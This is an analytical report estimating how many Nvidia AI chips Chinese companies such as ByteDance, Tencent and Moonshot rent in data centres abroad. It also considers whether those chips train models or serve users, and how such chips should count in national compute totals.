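The table puts planned and running chips in separate columns. It counts each B200, B300 or GB300 as 2.5 H100e and assumes Tencent's chips from Oracle are Blackwells. The planned column includes some chips that are already running, because nobody has published how much of the two Oracle arrangements has been completed.

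| Tenant | Owner and country | Chips | Planned or contracted, H100e | Reported running, H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | No count | Analyst's forecast |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | No count | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | Perhaps 3,000 H100s | | 3,000 | Aolani's statement of hardware value |
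| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed, Malaysia | 300 servers | | 2,400 (in 2025) | Wall Street Journal |
| Moonshot | Unnamed, Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | | No count | White House statement |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | 2,300 Blackwells | | 5,750 | Wall Street Journal |
| ByteDance | Unnamed, Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 17,500 (under consideration) | | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
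| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed, several countries | 86,000, mixed | | 86,000 to 190,000 | Nvidia's count, New York Times |
| Tencent | Oracle, several countries | 100,000, model unknown | 250,000 | No count | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Total | | | about 1.0 million | about 97,000 to 201,000 | |

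The planned total is almost the same as Zakaria's median, but it doesn't confirm his estimate, which is for April 2026, covers the whole world and includes unreported deals. The planned total covers one region and includes at least one deal that became public months after that date. If Tencent's chips from Oracle are H100s or H200s, the planned total falls to about 850,000.

The total for chips already running is far lower, and Megaspeed accounts for most of it. Without Megaspeed, public reports give figures for only about 11,000 H100e of running chips in the four countries. The true figure must be much higher, since ByteDance's Johor cluster would not have made the state a major AI hub if it were empty. If half of Grunewald's forecast for Johor and a quarter of Tencent's lease from Oracle are running, they add 375,000 H100e and bring the total to between about 470,000 and 580,000, though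 both fractions are guesses.

Oracle accounts for 88% of the planned total, so measuring its sites would make the sum far more accurate than finding another company like Aolani would. The table leaves out Batam because its 84,000 H100e may already be part of ByteDance's or Tencent's capacity. If the tenant is a different Chinese company, Batam's capacity should be added to the running column.

The table is certainly missing smaller deals as well. It names only a few owners, while Nvidia lists more than 1,000 cloud partners, roughly a third of them in Asia, according to Faisal. If one in ten of the Asian partners leased 2,000 H100e to Chinese customers unnoticed, that would add about 66,000 H100e. This is more than INF Tech, Nscale and Aolani's existing servers combined, but only about a tenth of what Grunewald expected in Johor.

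## Reported capacity in Japan, the Gulf, Europe and the United States

The named deals in Southeast Asia add up to about a million H100e on paper. The deals known elsewhere come to only about 50,000 to 90,000, and one Japanese company accounts for most of that. Chinese companies could be renting much more in the United States, because most of the world's AI chips are there, but nobody has published how many they rent.

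### Tencent's chips from Datasection

Tencent has access to B200s through Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that until recently sold data analytics and marketing services. The two contracts involved total $1.2 billion, and most of the chips are for Australia. Tan describes this slightly inaccurately as a single $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

| Site | Chips | Contract | H100e |
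|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, Japan | 5,000 B200s | three years, $406 million | 12,500 |
| Sydney, Australia | 10,000 B300s at first | three years, $800 million | 25,000 |

These details come from an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which summarises a Barron's report, also reports that the 15,000 chips are split between Osaka and Sydney. The correction cuts Japan's part of the deal to a third but leaves the worldwide total at 37,500 H100e.

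For the Osaka order, Datasection (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had procured 625 servers with 5,000 B200s, at the request of a potential client that it called "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". It gave the cluster's speed as over 100 exaFLOPS, or 100,000 PFLOPS. Dividing that by an H100's 8-bit speed gives about 50,000 H100e, which is four times too high. Half of the fourfold gap arises because the company counted 4-bit operations, which the B200 performs twice as fast as 8-bit ones. The remaining factor of two probably comes from a mode in which the chip skips zeros.

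The evidence that Tencent is the customer is weaker. Datasection owns the chips and rents them out, according to Benzinga's (2025) summary of a Financial Times report that relied on people familiar with the matter. Barron's had one source, who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied the connection, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Almost all of Datasection's AI revenue comes through an intermediary in Tokyo, NauNau Japan, so its financial results don't show who the final customer is. Tencent is probably the customer, since nobody seems to have offered another name, but the reports may share sources.

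### How many of Datasection's chips are running

Datasection began earning money from AI infrastructure in September 2025 and by October was taking in about 4.5 billion yen ($29 million) a month, so somebody is using its chips.

The $29 million a month is too much for the Osaka contract alone. Spread evenly over three years, that contract's $406 million is about $11 million a month, or $27,000 per chip per year. At that rate, $29 million a month would pay for about 13,000 chips. Datasection also forecasts 79.9 billion yen from its existing customer relationship in the year to March 2027, which would pay for about 19,000 chips, or 47,500 H100e, at the same rate. It lists its new sites separately.

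w.media reports that Datasection's software was operating 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand on 18 May 2026. This fits the forecast but not the article's own dates. The Sydney site and a new one in Inzai, near Tokyo, were due to start in July, and the Thai cluster was only a "highly probable" project. Perhaps the software also manages chips that other companies own, or the count includes machines that had yet to start work. The revenue suggests that more than 5,000 chips were running, but it doesn't show where they were.

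In April Datasection blamed late equipment for delays at the Sydney site, which contributed to yearly sales about 10% below its own revised forecast. The site's first 10,000 chips, equal to 25,000 H100e, need about 20 megawatts. That is 1,250 H100e per megawatt, close to the rate Epoch AI found at Batam. Datasection wants to double the site's power by January 2027 and eventually run 30,000 chips there, equal to 75,000 H100e.

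Datasection's other plans are far larger. Four of the projects it calls prospective would use a total of 270,000 chips, or 675,000 H100e, which is about the same as King's minimum estimate for all Chinese renting. Datasection paid about $52,000 each for the first Sydney chips, so 270,000 would cost roughly $14 billion at that price. In May it was trying to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. None of these projects is in its revenue forecast, and their chips should not be counted as rented.

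### What the price suggests about Tencent's other leases

The length of Datasection's contracts weakens the case that Tencent's much larger lease from Oracle in Southeast Asia is for Blackwells. The total price per chip is similar, but the Oracle lease runs for five years and Datasection's contracts run for three. Tencent therefore pays Oracle about $1.60 per chip per hour, compared with about $3.10 for Datasection.

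A customer who rents 100,000 chips for five years and pays 30% upfront should get a good discount, so the chips could still be Blackwells. They are about as likely to be H100s or H200s, which would total 100,000 H100 equivalents.

 

Renting is also expensive compared with buying. Datasection paid $272 million for the Osaka servers, and the tenant pays about one and a half times that over three years, then returns them. The contract comes to about $650,000 per server, which is still far less than the roughly $2 million that the disputed documents imply for Moonshot's servers in Qingyang, China, though those servers have newer chips and their contract may be longer.

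### The Gulf

Gulf countries have bought many advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two allowances total 175,000 H100e. Adding this to the Chinese total would assume that Chinese companies use the chips, and the sales are not evidence of that.

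G42 has a strong reason to avoid Chinese tenants, because renting to them would risk its supply of American chips. American officials were already worried that it worked with Chinese suppliers and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and in early 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese holdings, though the sale doesn't by itself stop it from renting chips to ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

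Datasection plans a project in the United Arab Emirates with 70,000 B300s, or another 175,000 H100e. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with National Pulse Group, a Dubai company, to explore a data centre of 150 to 180 megawatts. Datasection has not contracted for the project, which has no announced customer. Tencent would be an obvious candidate for tenant, given its reported role in Osaka and Sydney.

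### Europe

ByteDance's leases from Nscale in Norway and Iceland are the main evidence that Chinese companies rent computing power in Europe. The public chip count covers only the 2,304 B200s in Norway (5,760 H100e). Two financial figures suggest that the total is larger.

- CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026) reports that the Australian bank Macquarie has lent $332 million in connection with Nscale's ByteDance business. The Norwegian loan was about $46,000 per chip, and at that rate $332 million would finance about 7,300 chips, or 18,000 H100e.
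- Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, as Dina reports, or about $73 million. If that customer was still ByteDance, and it paid Datasection's Osaka rate, it was renting about 5,400 chips, or 13,500 H100e.

Both figures are well below what Nscale once expected. In April 2025 it was telling investors about a $2 billion contract to rent GB200s to ByteDance in Norway, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. ByteDance acknowledged the talks but questioned the size of the deal. At $80,000 per chip, $2 billion would have paid for 25,000 chips. The loan Nscale signed two months later covered less than a tenth as many.

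Moonshot's interest in Europe is at an even earlier stage. In early November 2026 it was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but also asked about training. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes the same search.

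If the chips were Blackwells, 8,000 would equal 20,000 H100e, but the total excludes enquiries because they are not rentals. A customer looking for 8,000 chips may also ask several providers, so adding up enquiries could count the same demand several times.

The talks may well have ended since. The US issued its new licence rule on 16 November, and that week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule also applies to data centres in Europe. At $80,000 per chip, the Indonesian deal would have covered about 1,900 chips, less than a quarter of the number Moonshot wanted in Europe.

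### The United States

Press reports in 2024 said ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, though it may have moved some of its work to Johor as Oracle expanded there. Google and Microsoft also offered chips to Chinese customers, and those chips could have been in any country outside China. None of the reports gives a chip count.

In May 2026 Tan still found solid evidence that Chinese companies rent computing power in third countries, but much less evidence that they rent it in the United States, where he thought it was "probably also happening". He thinks surveillance deters them, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. The providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they technically could.

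Fear of American surveillance explains a preference for Datasection or Aolani better than it explains the largest reported leases. Oracle is an American company, so a Chinese tenant with that fear would have reason to avoid its data centres in Johor as well as in Texas. Chinese companies may have other reasons to choose Malaysia, such as shorter distances to Asian users and developers willing to build for them. Leases in the United States may also be underreported, because journalists can notice an obscure company that orders 36,000 chips in Malaysia more easily than one more customer in a large American data centre.

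Tan also warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead, which could increase the American share even if it has been small so far.

### How much these places could change the total

The table leaves out projects without a reported Chinese tenant, including the one in Inzai, which will have 5,080 B300s (12,700 H100e).

| Place | Tenant | H100e | Stage | Strength of evidence |
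|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Tencent | 12,500 | Running | Strong for the chips, moderate for the tenant |
| Other chips implied by Datasection's forecast | Probably Tencent | up to 35,000 | Unclear | Weak, inferred from revenue |
| Sydney | Tencent | 25,000 | Contracted, start planned for July 2026 | Moderate |
| Norway and Iceland | ByteDance | 13,500 to 18,000 | Partly running | Strong for 5,760, weak for the rest |
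| Rest of Europe | Moonshot | 0 | Enquiry | Moderate for the talks |
| United States | ByteDance and perhaps others | No count | Unclear | Weak |

Without the chips inferred from Datasection's forecast, the total is between 51,000 and 55,500 H100e, about 5% of Zakaria's median for all Chinese renting. With them, it is as much as 90,500, or 9%. Even if none of the deals in the table were real, the worldwide estimate would change by less than the uncertainty about ByteDance's cluster in Johor.

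Rentals in the United States could change the total by more. The country has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022. If it also has 72% of King's 9 million rentable H100e, American data centres have about 6.5 million for rent. Each 1% of these that Chinese companies use would add 65,000 H100e, more than the Osaka, Sydney and Nscale leases combined. At 5%, they would be renting about 320,000, almost a third of Zakaria's median. The American share of rentable chips is probably below 72%, because King's figure excludes the chips that US frontier laboratories use, many of which are in the United States. If the share is 50%, each 1% would still add 45,000 H100e.

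## Whether the rented chips train models or serve users

Chinese companies rent chips at many sites in at least half a dozen countries, so the total overstates what any one company could do in a single project. To train a large model, a company runs thousands of linked chips on one job for weeks. Inference is easier to divide, because a small group of chips can answer a user without waiting for the rest. A million H100e split among a hundred sites could rank about as many videos as a million in one place, but the size of the largest site would normally limit the largest training run.

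ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries, each with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, which it keeps in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly older ones, and its 50,000 newest are scattered over several clusters. The article concludes that only the first country can train the next generation of leading models. China's rented chips are similar in quality to the first country's but scattered more like the second's.

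### Two kinds of delay

Zakaria estimated that the rented chips amount to a million H100e, but wrote in ChinaTalk that Chinese companies probably can't use them for large-scale training "due to latency requirements" (latency is the time a signal takes to travel). A reader replied that the distance between China and a foreign data centre shouldn't prevent training, which is correct for a single cluster.

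Beijing is about 4,400 km from Johor. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre, so a signal takes at least 44 milliseconds to get there and back, and perhaps 70 to 100 on real cables, which follow indirect routes. An engineer in Beijing who starts a five-week training run in Johor and checks its progress each morning will not notice this delay.

The delay that matters in training is between the chips, which constantly pass results to one another. A signal crosses a 100-metre cable in half a microsecond, and switches might bring the total to 5 microseconds. This delay depends on the data centre's network, so it is the same whether the customer is in Beijing or near the data centre.

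Distance becomes a problem if a company spreads one job over several sites. If the chips have to make 400 exchanges in sequence for each batch of training data, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the total is 2 milliseconds. If distance raises the time per exchange to 80 milliseconds, the total is 32 seconds, and the chips are idle for most of that time. Long-distance lines also carry too little data. By ChinaTalk's figures, each B200 in a group of eight can exchange about 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, while a 100-gigabit line between countries carries less than 1% of that.

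Developers can train the model separately at each site and combine the results occasionally. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, sending one full update over the 100-gigabit line takes 160 seconds. That delay is acceptable once an hour but not after every batch. Zakaria's remark is reasonable if he meant that nobody can run the whole rented pool as one machine, but it doesn't rule out large training runs at the biggest sites.

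Latency is a minor issue for most inference too. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. The delay matters more for a video app that has to choose the next clip before the user swipes.

### A training run on 36,000 B200s

Aolani planned a cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia, although some of the chips may never arrive. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates the new US rule's threshold of 12 million TPP with about 330 B200s. That implies that one B200 performs about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, and that the full cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^20.

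No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice. DeepSeek's V3 training run, for example, achieved about 17% of the peak 8-bit speed of its H800 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The H800s could in theory have done six times as many in the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed.

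At a slightly better utilization of 20%, the 36,000 chips would do about 3.2 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They would finish a training run of 10^26 operations, thirty times the size of V3's, in 36 days. The same run would take 24 days at 30% utilization and 18 days at 40%. A run five times as large would take about six months at 20%.

The same run would take much longer at the smaller sites that Chinese companies reportedly rent:

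| Site | Chips | Days for 10^26 operations at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 36 |
| Datasection, Sydney (contracted) | 10,000 B300s | 129 |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 257 |
| Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 558 |

Tencent would probably do better to train in Sydney and use its Osaka chips for other work, because the two sites are almost 8,000 km apart. If it could join the chips at both sites into one cluster, they would finish training in 86 days.

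Training with 4-bit numbers could cut all these times by up to half, and ChinaTalk reports that developers are already training newer models this way.

Small sites are still useful for training. Before and after the main training run, developers test designs on small models, refine the finished model and repeat failed experiments. They can do much of this on a few hundred or a few thousand chips. ByteDance wanted even the Aolani cluster for research and development, which could mean one big run or hundreds of small ones.

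### Data rules, data sets and contracts

Chinese tech companies may not move private data out of the country, according to the Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. A developer adapting a model to a Chinese bank's customer records therefore has to do that training in China. The reader who disputed Zakaria's remark also thought data rules were a bigger barrier than latency.

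The rules probably affect the first and largest stage of training much less, because developers can do it mainly with public text and code. They matter more for a company like ByteDance if it wants to train on what its Chinese users watch and write.

Text is also fairly easy to move. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can send in less than six days. Video files are much larger, and a company with petabytes of video might prefer to fly hard drives out, as one company did to Malaysia in 2025. The finished model is small by comparison. Caijing reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot could download the model over the same line in about six hours.

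Rental terms can be a greater obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, lists small allocations, queues and limited freedom to customise the system. Tenants also depend on the operator's timetable. Insiders described earlier rentals of Blackwell chips as costly and awkward to run.

Most of these complaints apply to shared capacity. A company that reserves a whole cluster for three or five years does not have to queue and can probably negotiate how the operator sets it up. It can still face delays, such as the late equipment at Tencent's site in Sydney. A long lease also gives the tenant a reason to serve users with the chips between training runs, since it pays for them either way.

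### Training abroad and serving at home

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, citing two people with direct knowledge. A Singapore operator said that "you need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models". The companies were increasingly using Chinese chips for inference. DeepSeek was an exception, according to the newspaper's sources, and trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the US bans.

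By August 2026 the industry called this pattern 外训内推, "train abroad, infer at home". Several data-centre workers told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had adopted it as a compromise. According to Caijing, the companies need foreign chips even though the racks in China's own data centres are on average only 71.4% full. Experts told the magazine that the shortage is only of the high-end computing power needed for very large models.

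The people in both reports work in or near the rental business, and neither report gives a share of chips or hours. Tencent later gave better evidence on its results call on 18 November 2026, two days after the US issued its licence rule. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule was affecting the training of its Hunyuan model and that the next version would take longer. It also reports that inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for the time being, though Tencent had left some prepaid computing contracts. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) also reports the delay. Executives have an interest in reassuring investors about revenue, but they had no obvious reason to invent a delay to their own model.

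Smaller developers have described the same problem. Moonshot, which the White House accuses of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand, warned that losing foreign computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story. If development time depended only on computing power, at least half of the computing power Moonshot uses for development would be abroad. This inference is crude because people and data also limit the pace. Cornelißen also cites new protections against distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model) as a cause of delay.

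Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) noted that Chinese developers had begun to train some models on Chinese chips, which they also used for inference. In December 2026 Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that ByteDance had completed the first stage of training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Analysts therefore can't assume that all of ByteDance's training happens abroad, though this doesn't contradict the Financial Times, which wrote about the company's Doubao models a year earlier.

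### Serving customers outside China

Chinese companies also have users abroad, whom the data-centre workers' phrase leaves out. The Financial Times found that Chinese tech companies use Southeast Asian data centres both to train models and to serve overseas customers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance want a larger share of the global cloud market. *Chinese Cloud Firms Ride AI Wave to Fast Track Global Expansion* (Chen and Li, 2025) describes Chinese cloud companies using their language models to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) found them expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. For overseas customers, a data centre in Johor can be closer than one in Shanghai, and using it avoids sending their data to China.

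This is good evidence that some rented chips serve users, but it doesn't show how many, because a cloud company's expansion also includes ordinary servers and chips that it owns.

TikTok may be the largest single user of this kind. ByteDance has not published how many AI chips TikTok uses, rented or owned. Corvino allowed 30,000 H100e for Chinese recommendation systems, including that of TikTok's sister app, Douyin, although he wrote in ChinaTalk that much of this work runs on more specialised chips. If TikTok needs as much computing power as all Chinese video and shopping apps together, and its chips are busy 55% of the time, it would need about 55,000 H100e, or 5% of Zakaria's median for rented chips. It could need several times more if ByteDance now uses larger models to choose videos.

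The purpose of the chips also matters legally, because the November rule has an exemption for recommender systems.

ByteDance's smaller clusters are hard to classify. The 2,304 B200s in Norway are too few to train a leading model, so they might serve TikTok's European users, but ByteDance could equally be using them for experiments.

### How the million might divide

Nobody has published how the rented chips are split between training and inference. Corvino's demand estimate allows a rough test of whether most of them train models. He estimates that all Chinese training, at home and abroad, needs 128,000 H100e, which is only 12% of Zakaria's median estimate for rented chips. Aolani's planned cluster alone, running continuously, could do a full year of Chinese training, as Corvino estimates it, in 138 days.

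Either most of the rented chips do something other than training, or at least one of the estimates is badly off. Corvino's figure is probably too low for late 2026, because he scaled it from DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model with 671 billion total parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Zakaria's figure may include chips that are not running yet. If training demand has tripled and only half of his million chips are installed, training could occupy about three-quarters of the rented chips, and the two estimates would be consistent. Both adjustments are guesses, but neither is extreme.

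Estimating the share of chips used for training by subtracting inference from the total is no easier, and the result could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Tencent told investors that its office assistant, WorkBuddy, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 卫夕指北. At Corvino's assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100e, WorkBuddy alone would need 5.2 million H100e running around the clock, nearly twice his estimate for all AI chips in China. The chips must be processing most of these tokens much faster than he assumed, perhaps because an assistant rereads the same documents many times and the system stores the earlier work.

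## Whose total the rented chips belong in

Aolani Cloud planned to run 36,000 B200s, equal to about 90,000 H100e, for ByteDance in Malaysia. An analyst could correctly assign these chips to any of three countries, depending on the counting method. They count as Malaysian by location and Chinese by user, because ByteDance's software would run on them. The owner's country is less obvious. Tom's Hardware describes Aolani as the formal owner and operator, and the company calls itself "Singapore-founded" in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). Its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, but Singapore seems the more sensible answer.

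If Oracle owned an identical cluster in Johor and leased it to ByteDance, the location and the user would stay the same, but the owner would be American. The user can also be American while the owner isn't. OpenAI, for example, has a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer, for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites (Wang 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*).

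| Cluster | By owner | By location | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani's, for ByteDance | Singapore | Malaysia | China |
| Oracle's in Johor, for ByteDance | United States | Malaysia | China |
| Firmus's, for OpenAI | Australia | Malaysia | United States |
| Nscale's in Norway, for ByteDance | United Kingdom | Norway | China |

Counting chips by user requires two conventions. The first is to trace each tenant to its ultimate parent company, since ByteDance, for example, signed for the Norwegian chips through a Singapore subsidiary. The US rule of November 2026 uses the same test, according to Morrison Foerster. The second is to treat the company whose software runs on the chips as the user, not the person it serves. Otherwise, a chip that chooses TikTok clips for viewers in Brazil would count as Brazilian. If Tencent Cloud sublets a chip to an Indonesian bank, the bank is the user, although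 Tencent still holds the lease.

### The effect on national shares

Chinese companies own about 5% of a world stock of 20 million H100e. Adding about one million rented H100e roughly doubles their share to 10%, but the same million then has to be subtracted from other owners' totals. Most of it should be subtracted from American companies, since Oracle accounts for 88% of the planned capacity in the named Southeast Asian deals. The table subtracts nine-tenths from the five largest American owners and the rest from everyone else.

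| Millions of H100e | Count by owner | Rented chips moved to China | Rented chips added but not subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 1.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle | 14.20 | 13.30 | 14.20 |
| Everyone else | 4.75 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| Total | 20.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |

The last column contains a million H100e that don't exist. For a comparison of the United States and China, the mistake is fairly harmless: the five American companies have 6.9 times as much as China with it and 6.5 times without it. Moving the rented chips at all matters much more, because the ratio by owner is 13.5. (The dates also differ. The stock is from December 2025 and the rental estimate from April 2026, when the world total was larger, so 10% is slightly too high.)

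If chips rented to Chinese companies aren't subtracted from the total of the country whose companies own them, a small country's total could be seriously overstated. Aolani's planned cluster and the chips Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites total 176,000 to 280,000 H100e. That could be a large share of the computing power that Singapore-based companies own or plan to own, and Chinese tenants may use most of it.

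The middle column counts chips by user only for Chinese tenants, so the 13.3 million still includes chips that American clouds rent to other foreign customers, such as German carmakers and Japanese banks. If these customers used a tenth of it, American users would be left with about 12 million. Comparing what American and Chinese companies can use requires counting every country's tenants this way, and nobody has published the data to do that.

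Double counting is most likely when each country's figure comes from a different kind of source. Suppose an analyst takes the American total from an ownership database, the Malaysian total from data-centre electricity, and the Chinese total from ChinaTalk. A cluster of 90,000 H100e that Oracle owns in Johor and ByteDance rents would then appear in all three totals and be counted as 270,000.

ChinaTalk divides its figure of 2.8 million H100e for China by the world's 20 million and concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the total. It adds that American customers could presumably reach some of the rented chips too. They can rent chips that cloud companies offer by the hour, but they can't use a cluster dedicated to ByteDance until its lease ends. Because customers in more than one country can have access to the same chips, national shares may add up to more than 100%.

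### Which count answers which question

The count by user is the right one for estimating what Chinese laboratories can train now, as long as it includes only installed chips.

Ownership is a better, though imperfect, guide to what Chinese companies would keep if foreign providers stopped serving them. If a ByteDance subsidiary owns servers in Malaysia, a Malaysian court or a landlord could still cut off the company's access to them. Conversely, if a foreign company owns chips in Shanghai, the Chinese government could seize them in a crisis. Chinese companies are least likely to lose the chips that they both own and keep in China.

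The chips' location matters most to the host country. At the power use per H100e that Epoch AI found at Batam, Aolani's 90,000 H100e would need about 77 megawatts from the Malaysian grid, whoever used them. Malaysia would also decide how to tax the site and which of its laws applied there.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, makes the legal argument for counting by location. A state can enforce its rules more easily on machines in its own territory than on machines abroad, where the other state may object. For example, it can require a check when a developer brings a model or data to a local data centre. This could give a country some power over AI even without large AI companies or a large market.

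Lehdonvirta and colleagues' own census shows that a count by location can reveal little about computing power. In October 2023 they listed the public cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) of six large American and Chinese providers. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but the United States had eight of the nine regions that offered H100s. Malaysia had one region, which offered only the V100, a chip from 2017. They could not count the chips in each region, and they left out private clusters, so a site like Aolani's would not have appeared.

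### Whether a long lease amounts to ownership

iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips, so it rented them. Its employees called the price high and said that using chips for a long time was effectively the same as owning them, according to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary of an older Financial Times report.

The contracts in Southeast Asia, many of which Tan puts at five to seven years, seem long enough to support the claim. Chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive, so the early years matter most. Suppose that an hour on a chip is worth half as much every two years. The tenant then gets this share of all the value that the chip will ever provide:

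| Length of use | Share of the chip's lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% |
| 3 years (Tencent's contracts with Datasection) | 65% |
| 5 years (Tencent's contract with Oracle) | 82% |
| 7 years | 91% |

The prices also support this conclusion, because the rent for Datasection's Osaka servers is about one and a half times their cost. A tenant who pays more than a chip costs and uses it for most of its valuable life gets nearly everything an owner would want from it, except the right to resell or move it.

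But this holds only if the lease runs to its end. A tenant who loses access after a year has had 29% of the value, while a company with the same chip in Shanghai can go on using it. The iFlytek employees appear to have been describing chips inside China, where state-backed computing centres were buying Nvidia chips to rent to sanctioned companies. The owner and the tenant answered to the same government, which wanted the arrangement to continue, so a long lease probably was close to ownership. A seven-year contract in Johor doesn't protect ByteDance from a government that is not a party to it.

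### Who can switch the chips off

Megaspeed's case shows how fast a tenant can lose its computing power. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, if it had bought chips for its own data-centre use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 24 November, after Washington had blacklisted both companies, his ministry said it would advise data centres not to serve them. DayOne, which rented 18 megawatts of space to Speedmatrix, began contacting its lenders the same day and is now ending the contracts, according to *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today.

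At the Batam rate, 18 megawatts could run about 21,000 H100e, or about 13,000 if the chips are H100s. Megaspeed's customers stand to lose that capacity however long their own contracts were. Megaspeed may still own the servers, but it needs another building that will take them, so owning chips abroad doesn't guarantee their use either.

This suggests a fourth way to classify chips, by who can stop the user from using them. Several companies and governments could do so with Aolani's cluster, but only the Chinese government could easily do so with chips that ByteDance owns in Shanghai.

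The criterion of who can stop a chip predicts what a tenant would lose in a dispute better than the length of the lease does. It is a poor basis for national totals, because several governments can stop the same chip and none of them may be able to use it. Washington's ability to cut off ByteDance in Johor, for example, doesn't give an American laboratory 90,000 more H100e. Whether a government can stop a chip is also partly a guess until it does so. The criterion therefore works best as a note beside each cluster.

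### What host countries claim

Host governments often present the chips in their countries as a national achievement. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said of a development in Johor that "building our own AI is essential", according to Converge Digest. In the Philippines, a company press release carried by Thailand Business News, *YCO Cloud and Aolani partner* (2026), calls a cluster involving Aolani the country's first renewable-powered "Sovereign AI infrastructure".

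Malaysia has a strong claim to the rented chips if they are counted by location. According to the research firm DC Byte, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, the country has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia. But *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are behind the next expansion of AI capacity there, so much of that capacity will count as American if it is counted by owner.

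ISIS Malaysia's *Owning the future* (2025) uses a stricter standard. It defines a sovereign AI cloud as infrastructure that the government controls and that keeps the nation's data and computing power inside its borders. Anwar allocated RM2 billion (nearly $500 million) to build one. At Aolani's price of about $69,000 per chip, the allocation would buy 7,000 B200s, or 17,500 H100e, if none of it went to buildings, power or staff. Those chips would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of the cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance.

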